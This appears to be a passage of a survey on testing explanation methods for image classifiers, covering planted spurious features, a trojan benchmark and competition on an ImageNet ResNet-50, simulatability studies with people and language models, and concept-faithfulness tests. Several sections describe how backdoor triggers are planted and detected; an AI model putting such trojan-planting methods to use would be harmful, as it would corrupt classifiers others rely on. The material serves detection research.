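Most participants who saw the classifier with the background fault said its map had not highlighted the part they expected. This suggests that people can use a gradient map or SmoothGrad to notice something odd, though some still recommended the classifier. The reasons participants gave for the other faults are harder to interpret. As a reviewer pointed out, participants could choose only one reason, and a wrong label is more obvious than a strange map, so people who used both would probably have cited the label. Adebayo and colleagues add that people who couldn't recognise dog breeds might have relied more on the maps.

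### Faults that nobody suspects

A developer can easily spot a sky behind every bird once a map highlights it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied whether explanations help when the developer does not know what to look for. They planted three features, each tied to one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a slight blur of the background. The tasks were estimating age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds.

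They confirmed each fault with a spurious score. If $f(x)$ is the network's label for image $x$, $x^{+t}$ is the same image with the planted feature added, and $j$ is the class tied to that feature, the score is

$$\mathrm{SC} = \Pr\left(f(x^{+t}) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\right)$$

The score uses only images that the network rejects for class $j$. If the network rejects 200 hand X-rays for the youngest age group and accepts 180 of them after the tag is added, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every planted feature.

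This time the researchers included the control that the 2020 study lacked. They measured how well the maps for pictures with the tag matched an answer key that marks only the tag. In the table, the number before the slash is for the network that uses the tag, and the number after it is for the normal network.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
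| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The normal network's maps match the key almost as closely as the faulty network's, and for gradient maps of dogs they match it better, so the first numbers alone make the maps seem better at finding the tag than they are. A developer has only one network and one map, and a match of 0.7 could come from either kind of network. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation separate the two networks best on the hand X-rays, with a gap of about 0.2, but integrated gradients has almost no gap on dogs. All the methods performed poorly on the blur.

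A map can't highlight the tag if none of the developer's pictures contain it. To test this case, the researchers compared maps from the faulty and the normal network on pictures without the tag. They reasoned that if the maps were similar, a developer couldn't use them to detect the fault. For the three methods other than guided backpropagation, the maps differed, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. These differences don't show that a developer could detect the fault, because two normal networks trained separately might also produce different maps, and a developer rarely has a normal network to compare with.

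TCAV, a concept method, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those specific concepts. When they tested only other concepts, they found no significant difference between the faulty network and the normal one.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned only some participants about possible spurious features. The table gives the median rating on the same 1-to-5 scale.

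| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the other combinations were ineffective, which slightly understates SmoothGrad's effect. Even without a warning, people shown SmoothGrad rated the faulty network one point lower than the normal one, whereas people without any explanation rated both at 4. Still, a rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from using the network. Adebayo and colleagues advise using attribution maps to confirm a suspicion, by computing the map on images that contain the suspected feature and for the class it is thought to favour.

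### Twelve faults in one ImageNet network

Feature synthesis doesn't need a picture that contains the fault, so it might do better on unsuspected ones. Casper and colleagues built a benchmark to test this. They planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50, of a kind that security researchers call trojans, in which a trigger in the image produces an unrelated label:

- Four triggers are small patches. A smiley emoji pasted anywhere in a picture turns the label into "bullfrog" 96 percent of the time.
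- Four are styles applied to the whole picture. A piggy bank redrawn in the style of jellybeans becomes a "ruler" 96 percent of the time.
- Four are ordinary objects. A photograph that happens to contain a fork becomes a "cicada" 31 percent of the time.

Half of the patches and styles change the network's label only on pictures of one class. For example, a strawberry patch makes the network label a red wolf "goose", but the training data also included pictures of other classes that had the patch and kept their correct labels. Casper and his co-authors altered one picture in 3,000 for each patch or style and relabelled about one in 1,500 for each object. The network's accuracy on clean pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points.

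They first tried 16 attribution tools on 100 pictures that contained a patch, using this network and a VGG-19 with the same patches. They correlated each map with the true position of the patch. Only occlusion, applied to one region at a time, consistently beat an edge detector. Gradient maps, LIME and a few others beat it modestly on average. These are poor results given that every picture contained the trigger, but comparing each map with the whole patch may be too strict a test. A network could recognise the smiley by its mouth alone, and a faithful map that highlighted only the mouth would correlate weakly with the whole patch.

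The choice of measure matters here too. Casper and colleagues' website describes a version of this test that uses the average distance between the map and the true position. A patch covers only about 8 percent of the picture, so a blank map would be right about the other 92 percent by that measure, while correlation would give it no credit.

For feature synthesis, the researchers tested seven existing methods and two of their own. Each method produced ten images per fault. A hundred people saw each method's images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. A separate group of a hundred saw the images from all nine methods together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four faults of each type.

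| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images that maximise the class logit, drawn by a small pattern-making network | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patches, optimised pixel by pixel to cause the wrong label | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Patches from an image generator, optimised one at a time | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Patches from a generator retrained for each fault | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
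| SNAFUE, which searches real photographs for pieces that act like synthetic patches | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine methods together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The other four methods scored between 12 and 24 percent overall. Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools can compete with attribution tools while needing less data, and that combining several tools is the best strategy, but the combination's lead over the best single method was not statistically significant. For styles, people who saw the images from all the methods did worse than chance, so the images apparently misled them.

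Each method's average combines very different results for different faults. When patches were optimised one at a time, 98 percent of people identified the fork, compared with only 1 percent for the retrained generator, although everyone who saw the generator's images for the sandwich identified it. If we treat the 12 faults as a random sample of possible faults, the best method's average of 47 percent has a standard error of about 11 points, so a different method could easily score highest on another 12 faults.

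The researchers also tried replacing the people with CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP did worse overall, and its scores put a different method first. Its average confidence in the correct answer was highest, at 0.21, for a method with which people did no better than guessing, and was only 0.06 for the method that helped people most.

A multiple-choice test is easier than real debugging because the true cause is always on the list. Someone who would not have thought of a fork may recognise it in a list of eight options. The test therefore falls between the warned and unwarned conditions of the 2022 study.

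### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the follow-up competition, which had two challenges. (SaTML is a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.) The first was to help people find the 12 published faults more than 49 percent of the time, the rate reached with the combined tools. The second was to name the triggers of four other faults, which the organisers had planted and kept secret, without a list of options.

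According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition's official results page, a team led by Jieun Yun set a new record in the first challenge. Yun's team and Angus Nicolson also named all four secret triggers. Five entries attempted them:

| Secret fault | Share of pictures affected | Correct entries | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon becomes "lawn mower" | 24% | 5 of 5 | none |
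| Carrot becomes "drum" | 32% | 3 of 5 | barrel, basket |
| Chair becomes "coho salmon" | 18% | 4 of 5 | white dog |
| Potted plant becomes "punching bag" | 40% | 3 of 5 | boxing gloves, Christmas tree |

These results are impressive because the entrants had no options to choose from and each fault affected fewer than half of the pictures with the trigger. But both perfect entries relied on a second network without the planted faults. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, turns words into directions in the network's internal activations and measures how strongly each word affects a class score. It then lists the words to which the faulty network is most sensitive compared with a normal ImageNet network. Yun's team trained an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong label, and also compared the predictions of the faulty and normal networks.

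A developer investigating a natural fault has no otherwise identical network without the fault to use for comparison. If cows stand on grass in the training data, any other network trained on that data will probably associate cows with grass too, so comparing the two would hide the fault. A network trained on different data might help, but it would differ in many other ways.

Some guesses marked wrong may point to real faults. "Boxing gloves" counted as an error for "punching bag", but an ImageNet network may well associate the two, because photographs of punching bags often include gloves. The answer key lists only the faults the organisers planted, so a tool gets no credit for finding one that arose naturally. The benchmark can therefore underestimate a tool that would be useful to a developer.

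Style triggers remained difficult to identify. Casper and colleagues say that either current tools can't reveal them or people can't recognise them in the tools' output. The comparison between types of fault isn't quite fair, since people chose among words for the object triggers and among pictures for the others.

### Watching a fault grow

Most of these tests compare a map with a known answer at a single point in training, and the result depends on how exact that answer is. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a fault gradually and checks whether the map changes with it. The researchers continue training a clean network on pictures with a trigger and save copies during training. For each copy, they record the probability of the planted label and the share of the trigger that lies within the map's top 10 percent of pixels. Each explanation method's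 score is the correlation between these two series. In their example with a small ResNet, gradient maps scored 0.98 and LIME scored 0.61.

The clean starting network is a built-in control. A method that always highlights the trigger because of its sharp edges would show no trend, so this highlighting would not raise its correlation. But correlation does not measure the size of the change. Suppose the probability rises through 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. One method's maps cover 10, 20, 40, 55 and 60 percent of the trigger, and another's cover 1.0, 1.2, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.0 percent. Both methods have a correlation of 1. A random map would cover about 10 percent on average, so the second method's maps are worse than random at every stage, and no developer would find the fault with them. Evaluations should report the coverage alongside the correlation.

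### Mosaics and synthetic pictures

A researcher can build pictures in which the position of the correct evidence seems certain, instead of planting a fault. In a mosaic test, such as the Grid Pointing game, the researcher arranges photographs of several classes in a grid and computes an explanation map for one class. The usual measure is the share of the map's positive values that falls in the tile showing that class. In a grid of four tiles, a map that treats all the tiles alike would score about 0.25.

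This test assumes that the evidence for a class lies only in its own tile. Suppose one tile shows a cow on grass and another shows a horse on grass. If the network uses grass as evidence for cows, the grass under the horse also raises the cow score. A faithful cow map would then highlight part of the horse's tile and score lower on the test. A researcher can check the assumption by replacing the horse's tile and measuring the cow score again. The test also can't show whether the map highlights the cow or the grass within the correct tile, which is usually what a developer wants to know.

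The synthetic dataset in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) is designed so that the background can't help a network guess the class. Its six classes are circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty. The shapes have random colours, sizes, angles and positions, and they appear on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes have the same range of backgrounds, and the test scenes differ from the training scenes. Four networks reached about 99 percent accuracy, and the correct explanation for each image is the shape itself.

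The dataset's main purpose is to test measures of faithfulness. The researchers computed maps with ten attribution methods, scored each map against the key, and checked how well measures that don't use the key agreed with that score. Average Drop agreed least and ARCC agreed most. ARCC, which the researchers developed, combines ROAD with measures of a map's stability and of how much of the picture it highlights. ARCC and ROAD did about equally well on FunnyBirds, an older set of computer-generated birds that lets researchers remove a part such as the beak and measure the effect.

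A faithful map can highlight background on the shapes dataset, although the paper calls any such highlighting "definitely an error". Equal backgrounds guarantee that the background doesn't predict the class, but it can still affect the class score of a particular picture. For example, a round face in the crowd could raise the circle logit without changing the label, and a faithful map would then highlight the face.

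The shape's pixels may also be the wrong ground truth. A network might recognise a triangle by a single corner, in which case a map that marked only that corner would be faithful but score poorly. A network also has to use the interior of a circle to tell whether it is empty or filled, but if the ground truth contains only coloured pixels, the interior of an empty circle would be marked as irrelevant. FunnyBirds is less exposed to such problems because its correctness score compares the importance a map gives to each part with the measured effect of removing that part.

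### From planted faults to natural ones

Casper and colleagues warn that planting a fault tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the label, so planted faults may be much easier to find than natural ones. The 2022 study required a planted feature to change at least 85 percent of the network's answers. In Beery and colleagues' wildlife pictures, by comparison, moving to new camera sites only about doubled the error rate. A method that misses planted faults will probably miss natural ones too, but finding planted faults doesn't show that it can find natural ones.

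The strength of the link doesn't fully determine how easy a trigger is to find, though. In the benchmark by Casper and colleagues, the object triggers were the easiest to find even though they worked least often, and the style triggers were the hardest even though they worked 82 to 100 percent of the time. Two of the competitors, Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, found that maximising the class logit tended to produce the ordinary features of the class and obscure the planted ones, so the planted links were not strong enough to stand out with their method.

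The strangeness of planted links may matter more. Someone who sees a fork in a synthesised image for "cicada" knows at once that something is wrong, but a developer could see grass in an image for "cow" and not recognise it as a fault, because grass looks reasonable there. The benchmark measures whether people can identify the trigger, while debugging a natural fault also requires them to judge whether the trigger should affect the classification. In the 2022 study, even people who had been warned mostly failed to reject the faulty network.

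There is some direct evidence that these tools also find natural faults. Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE on a network without planted faults and found, for example, that a cat in a picture of an envelope can make the network label it a carton, and that young children can make it label a tandem bicycle a tricycle. They confirmed such findings by pasting pieces of real photographs into other pictures. But SNAFUE named only one of the four secret triggers in the competition, so its score on planted faults would have been a poor guide to its usefulness for finding these natural ones.

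A developer can make the test more relevant by planting faults that resemble the suspected ones. For an X-ray classifier, the developer could add a faint mark to 60, 80 or 100 percent of the pneumonia cases in the training data, train a copy of the network at each percentage, and measure each copy's spurious score. If a tool reveals the mark only in copies with a spurious score above 0.9, finding nothing in the original network is weak evidence that it has no weaker faults.

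## Testing whether an explanation predicts the classifier's answers

Planted faults can test an explanation only on a network that someone has deliberately altered. On any other network, a developer can test whether the explanation helps people predict the network's answers to new images. Suppose a classifier tells huskies from wolves, and an explanation suggests that the classifier relies on snow. Someone who believes this will predict that the classifier labels a husky in snow as a wolf. If people with the explanation predict better than people without it, the explanation probably contains something true about the network.

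Researchers use the term simulatability for whether an explanation predicts the classifier's answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation from counterfactual simulation. Forward simulation is predicting the output for a given input. Counterfactual simulation starts with an input whose output and explanation are known, and the task is to predict the output after the input is changed.

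### The gain over a control group

An accurate classifier is easy to predict without any explanation. If it labels 95 percent of photographs correctly, a person who simply names the animal will match it 95 percent of the time. The evaluator therefore needs a control group that sees the same pictures and the same answers but no explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, divide the accuracy of one group by that of the other:

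$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\Pr\left(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\right)}{\Pr\left(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\right)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's label for a new image. $\psi^{(K)}$ is a person's guess at that label after studying $K$ images with the network's labels and explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}$ is the guess of a person who studied the same images and labels without explanations. If people guess correctly 75 percent of the time with explanations and 60 percent without, the utility is 1.25. A value of 1 means that the explanations didn't help.

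In two of their three experiments, Colin and his co-authors also chose images so that the network was wrong on half of them. A participant who just named the right animal would therefore match the network's answer only half the time. They hid the explanations during the test because an explanation can reveal the network's answer. If a map always highlights the top of the picture for "wolf" and the bottom for "husky", anyone can predict the label without learning why the network chose it. Jacovi and Goldberg's false but useful heat maps would probably fail a test like this, although they would pass if participants could see them during it.

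Seeing any map might make people look more carefully. To check for this, another group saw maps that were computed without the network and showed what stands out visually in each picture.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

About 240 people recruited online took part in each experiment, and each person saw only one kind of map or none. They went through three rounds, each with five examples followed by seven test images. The first network told huskies from wolves by the background. The second sorted leaves into two plant families that a layperson can't tell apart by shape. The third was an ImageNet ResNet-50 that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows the utility over all three rounds.

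| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Visual salience, without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from 62 to 82 percent, and occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. For leaves, only the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly. No map helped with foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that an uninformative map is worse than none, but the last row doesn't really support this, since its values are close to 1 and one is above 1.

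The ranking depends heavily on the task. Gradient maps were among the most useful methods for leaves but among the least useful for wolves. A developer who had tested only on wolves would have chosen Grad-CAM, which gave no significant benefit in the other two experiments.

Colin and his co-authors think attribution maps fail on foxes because they show which regions the network uses but not which features of those regions matter. A map may highlight the ears of both species without indicating whether the network responds to their size, shape or colour. To test this, they scored how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look, using a metric that approximates human judgements. The maps were less useful on tasks where the regions looked more alike. This fits their explanation, but with only three tasks, anything else that made the fox task hard could produce the same pattern.

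### Faithfulness scores and usefulness

Colin and colleagues found a weak, possibly negative, relationship between how faithful maps were, as measured by deletion scores, and how useful they were. On wolves and leaves, some of the maps with the best deletion scores were among the least useful.

They call this alarming for the field, since such scores drive the development of new methods. But faithful maps may be too complicated for people to use, or deletion may be a poor measure of faithfulness. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, though there is plenty of other evidence for the second. The wolf experiment gave some support for the first, since simpler maps (those that compress into smaller files) were more useful, but the result for leaves was inconclusive.

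A network whose explanations are exact by design avoids the doubt about deletion. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) built a bird classifier that scores each part of the bird, and each pair of parts, using only the pixels of that part or pair. The logit is the sum of these scores. When a part was removed, the effect predicted by the classifier's explanations had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual effect, compared with at most 0.34 for competing part-based classifiers.

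In a pilot study, 33 people used the exact explanations and three other kinds for two tasks. In the first, they saw explanations for four candidate species and chose the one they thought belonged to the true species. With the exact explanations, their choice matched the network's prediction 51.5 percent of the time, compared with 38.4 percent with Grad-CAM and 25 percent expected from guessing. In the second, they judged from a single explanation whether a hidden prediction was correct. They were right 53.4 percent of the time with the exact explanations, just above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and 64.6 percent of the time with Grad-CAM.

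The more faithful explanation was not the more useful one for spotting errors, though the margins of error are about ten points either way. The first result is also only an indirect measure of how well people predicted the network's answers. Tomczyk and colleagues asked people for the bird's true species, then counted how often their answer matched the network's prediction. Whenever the network was right, anyone who guessed the species correctly was also counted as having predicted the network. The study had no group without explanations to show how often that happened.

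### Choosing a network and predicting the effect of blur

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited people with machine learning experience for tasks closer to a developer's work. In the first, participants judged which of two networks was more likely to classify an image correctly. Both networks were supposed to detect trains and buses, but the researchers had trained one of them on mislabeled images of cars, vans and trucks. In the second, participants saw a network's answer for a photograph and predicted whether blurring a large rectangle of the photograph would change that answer.

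Everyone first studied 32 examples. Some people saw maps only with these examples, and others also saw them during the test. Besides SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the researchers used "oracle" maps, which were artificial maps drawn by simple rules so that their pattern revealed the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Maps | Choosing a network | Predicting the effect of blur |
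|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0 | 65.3 |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6 | 63.1 |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2 | 54.2 |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6 | 68.1 |

None of the differences from the first row was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is only weak evidence that the maps are useless, because each figure has a margin of error of 9 to 12 points and the study could easily have missed a gain of ten points. The oracle result is more worrying, because those maps practically contained the answer and people who had them during the test still got a quarter to a third of the questions wrong. The largest difference was that people who had SmoothGrad maps during the first test did 19 points worse than people with no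 maps, which narrowly missed significance.

Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe the networks, and they conclude that explanations made the descriptions more accurate. That holds only for the oracle maps in the first task, where 42 percent of people who saw them mentioned that one network mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with 17 percent of people without maps. In the blur task, the maps seem to have distracted people. The simplest pattern in that task was that blurring didn't change the network's answer when it had found no train or bus before the blur. This pattern was described by 83 percent of people without maps, but only 12.5 percent of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

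Participants missed the pattern involving rejected images. A map of a rejected image still highlights parts of the image, and participants tried to interpret those parts. One concluded that the network looks for streaks of similar colour.

### Rebuilding the outputs from concepts

Experiments with people are slow, and a bad result may be due to the people or to the explanation. A surrogate replaces the people with a formula or a small model that takes the explanation as input and is meant to reproduce the network's outputs.

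Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, apply this to methods that find concepts automatically. Such a method picks out a few directions in the network's last layer of activations, illustrates each with image patches, and gives each an importance for a class. The surrogate multiplies and adds:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{k} \alpha_{ik}\, c_{ik}(x)$$

Here $c_{ik}(x)$ is how strongly concept $k$ of class $i$ is present in the image, $\alpha_{ik}$ is its importance, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the rebuilt logit. If "horns" has presence 2 and importance 1.5, and "hide" has presence 1 and importance 0.5, the rebuilt cow logit is 3.5. Kumar and Ahuja compare the rebuilt outputs with the real ones for every class, using the average error of the logits and an error for the probabilities:

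$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|p_i - \hat{p}_i\right|$$

The error is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1. If the real probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the rebuilt ones are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the error is 0.2.

They kept the surrogate simple because a strong one can reproduce the classifier's labels even when the explanation is uninformative. An earlier test inserted a trainable network with about a million weights between the concepts and the output. When Kumar and Ahuja gave this network random concepts, it reproduced the original label on 97.6 percent of images. With a perfect explanation, made from the classifier's own weights, it did so on only 9 percent. When trained with a different loss, it scored about 6 percent on both, so the training was evidently unreliable as well. Another earlier test ignored the importances, so scrambling them did not change its result.

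The table shows the results of their own test on a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 classes. The first three rows are artificial explanations used to check the test, and the other rows are explanations from published methods, each using five concepts per class.

| Explanation | Same label | Probability error | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own weights | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Own directions, random importances | 97.5% | 0.862 | 2.70 |
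| Random directions and importances | 1.3% | 0.883 | 3.17 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 |

Five of the seven methods reproduce the label at least 90 percent of the time, but the results on the other measures are worse. The bottom four methods have a larger logit error than the random explanation in the third row. Even the sparse autoencoder, which has the smallest errors, ranks the classes quite differently from the network, with a rank correlation of 0.37.

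Kumar and Ahuja attribute much of this to out-of-class images. Most of the methods find the concepts for "cow" using only pictures of cows. But the network also computes a cow logit for pictures of horses and teapots, which those concepts describe badly. The rebuilt label can still be right, as long as the correct class has the highest rebuilt logit.

Their test covers only the last layer, and it can't show whether a direction labelled "horns" responds to horns.

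### An agent that tests its own explanation

A third kind of predictor is an AI agent that writes an explanation in words, predicts which images should score high if it is true, and tries them. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built one on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given a classifier and a class, it works in a loop:

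1. The agent generates and edits pictures, records the class scores, and proposes an attribute that the classifier relies on, such as an educational setting for "teddy bear".
2. A separate copy of the language model writes prompts for ten pictures of teddy bears with this attribute and ten without it, and an image generator draws them.
3. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, the agent looks for what the high-scoring pictures have in common and starts again. In this case it found that the bears with high scores were with a child.

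It usually stopped after two to four rounds, with a limit of ten.

To evaluate the agent, Li and his or her colleagues constructed 130 classifiers with known dependences.

Each test model combines an object detector with a second model that lowers the score when a chosen attribute is missing. For example, a bird scores lower without a beach behind it. The main measure, predictiveness, is the share of 20 newly generated pictures for which the agent's description correctly predicts a high or low score. Predictiveness rose over the rounds and came close to that of the correct description. It ended higher than for three alternatives, including the best of ten runs of a similar agent that didn't check its conclusions.

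The agent's advantage was smaller when GPT-4 judged which description was closer in meaning to the true one. GPT-4 chose the agent's description over those of the alternatives 59 to 62 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no preference. A wrong description can still predict well if the attribute it names usually accompanies the real one. For a detector that responded to wooden benches or to benches on beaches, the agent's description was traditional park benches in natural settings, and such benches are often made of wood.

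That detector came from a small extra test in which each classifier had two attributes. The agent found both attributes in four cases out of five when a high score required both, but in only one of five when either was enough, probably because it stopped once it had a description that worked. Removal tests also have trouble when evidence is redundant in this way.

Generated pictures can also include details that the prompt didn't specify. Li and colleagues noticed that their generator almost always produced a man in response to prompts for a person wearing a tie. If a tie detector relies on the presence of a man, nearly every picture then gets a high score, and the agent has few low-scoring pictures for comparison. The agent still found the dependence when the researchers deliberately biased the generator towards men, but it needed more rounds.

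When five findings about two widely used models were retested on real photographs, all five effects kept the same direction but changed in size. For a street-scene detector, pedestrians at crosswalks scored 0.54 and other pedestrians 0.33 in generated pictures, compared with 0.49 and 0.07 in real ones. For CLIP, the advantage of a classroom when recognising a teacher shrank from 0.05 in generated pictures to 0.02 in real ones. Generated pictures may therefore be good enough to show that a model depends on something in the scene, but not to measure how much.

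Both sets of test pictures contain the object, so the agent can establish that a teacher scores higher in a classroom, but its self-check doesn't test whether CLIP detects a teacher in an empty classroom.

### Language models in place of human participants

Some researchers replace the human participants with a language model, which is cheaper but brings back the problem of prior knowledge. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues studied this problem with text classifiers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). They balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong on half the examples, and gave the language model only the task and the class names. The language model still matched the classifier's answers more than 70 percent of the time on several datasets.

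Always giving the correct answer would have scored 50 percent, so the language model must have made at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors too, presumably because both misclassify the same ambiguous texts. Balancing right and wrong answers, as Colin and colleagues did, therefore doesn't fully remove the influence of prior knowledge, and the control group is still needed.

Hiding the class names creates another problem, because an explanation can then score well just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class 0" and tried an "explanation" that only revealed which name belonged to which label. It beat every real concept method, although it contained no information about how the classifier works. They recommend including such an explanation as a control and testing mostly on the classifier's errors. Their language models were small, with up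 to 15 billion parameters, and a stronger one might make better use of explanations or manage even better without them.

The same control is possible for images. *WeNLEX* (2026), which generates written explanations for a chest X-ray classifier, tests whether a medical vision-language model can reproduce the classifier's answer from the explanation alone, the X-ray alone, and both together. The gain from the explanation is the difference between the last two results.

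### Predicting a network and repairing it

A developer who knows that a network calls every animal in snow a wolf can predict its answers well, but still has to find a way to change them. Removing the snow from the training pictures might help, or the network might start relying on the pine trees behind the wolves instead.

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) translated a ResNet-18's internal representation of each misclassified image into CLIP's and used CLIP to classify it. If CLIP classified it correctly, the representation was probably sound and the error lay in the network's last layer. About 60 percent of the misclassifications were of this kind, and the rest arose earlier in the network. A related check detected misclassified images at runtime with about 80 percent accuracy. A developer can use these results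 to see when the network is likely to be wrong and which part to examine, but Hu and colleagues leave retraining and repair to future work.

People can also correct a classifier's prediction without understanding the error. In *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), eight machine learning practitioners used a tool that lists the internal components behind a CLIP prediction and lets the user turn each one up or down. One task involved pictures that CLIP misclassified because of text written on them, and the other involved a gender bias in recognising occupations. All eight corrected the predictions in both tasks, but one fixed the text problem on the fourth attempt without having recognised what was wrong or which component was responsible.

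That person had corrected a prediction without being able to predict the network's answers. The correction also applied to one particular picture, and three participants warned that such corrections might not carry over to others. Labarta and colleagues add that both faults were easy to see in the pictures and that a success rate of 100 percent is weak evidence about subtler faults. Another participant worried about side effects and asked for a global score next to the controls, so that users could see how a local correction affects results on all the other images.

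## Explanations that are too narrow or too broad

Like a correction, an explanation can fit one picture but fail on the rest. "This network recognises wolves by snow" is a claim about every picture. If it is true, the pictures the network labels "wolf" should contain snow, and the others should not. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) interpret descriptions of neurons in language models the same way in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. A neuron described as "years between 2000 and 2003" should be active on all mentions of those years and on nothing else.

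An explanation treated as a rule is too narrow if the network accepts images that don't fit it, and too broad if the network rejects images that do. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies on two hospital marks. An explanation that includes only one of them is too narrow, and a developer who uses it to repair the classifier will leave the other mark in place. "Any writing on the film" is too broad, and a developer who believes it will waste time erasing harmless labels.

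### Recall and precision

Let $A$ be the set of images that the network accepts and $T$ the set of images that fit the rule, with vertical bars for the number of images in a set. For a single unit inside the network, $A$ contains the images on which its activation is above some threshold. Then

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{|A \cap T|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{|A \cap T|}{|T|}$$

Recall is the share of accepted images that fit the rule, and a narrow rule lowers it. Precision is the share of fitting images that the network accepts, and a broad rule lowers it. (Dasgupta and colleagues' version of sufficiency is precision under another name.) Two common measures count both kinds of error:

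$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap T|}{|A| + |T|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap T|}{|A \cup T|}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and IoU stands for intersection over union. They always rank rules in the same order, because $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1 + \text{IoU})$.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a unit that responds only to pets. They imagine six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three.

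| Description | Recall | Precision | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The explanation "animal" has perfect recall because all three pictures the unit accepts show animals, and "dog" has perfect precision because the unit accepts every dog. Only F1 and IoU are higher for "pet" than for the other explanations.

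Some researchers treat the unit as a detector of the concept, instead of treating the description as a prediction of the unit's activity. This swaps recall and precision, so readers have to check which convention a paper uses.

### How rarity hides a rule that is too broad

In the pets example, the unit accepts half of the pictures. Most classes are much rarer. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. Suppose a network accepts 50 of them for some class, and a rule fits 500, including 45 of the 50 that the network accepts. The rule covers nearly everything the network accepts, but it also fits 455 photographs that the network rejects.

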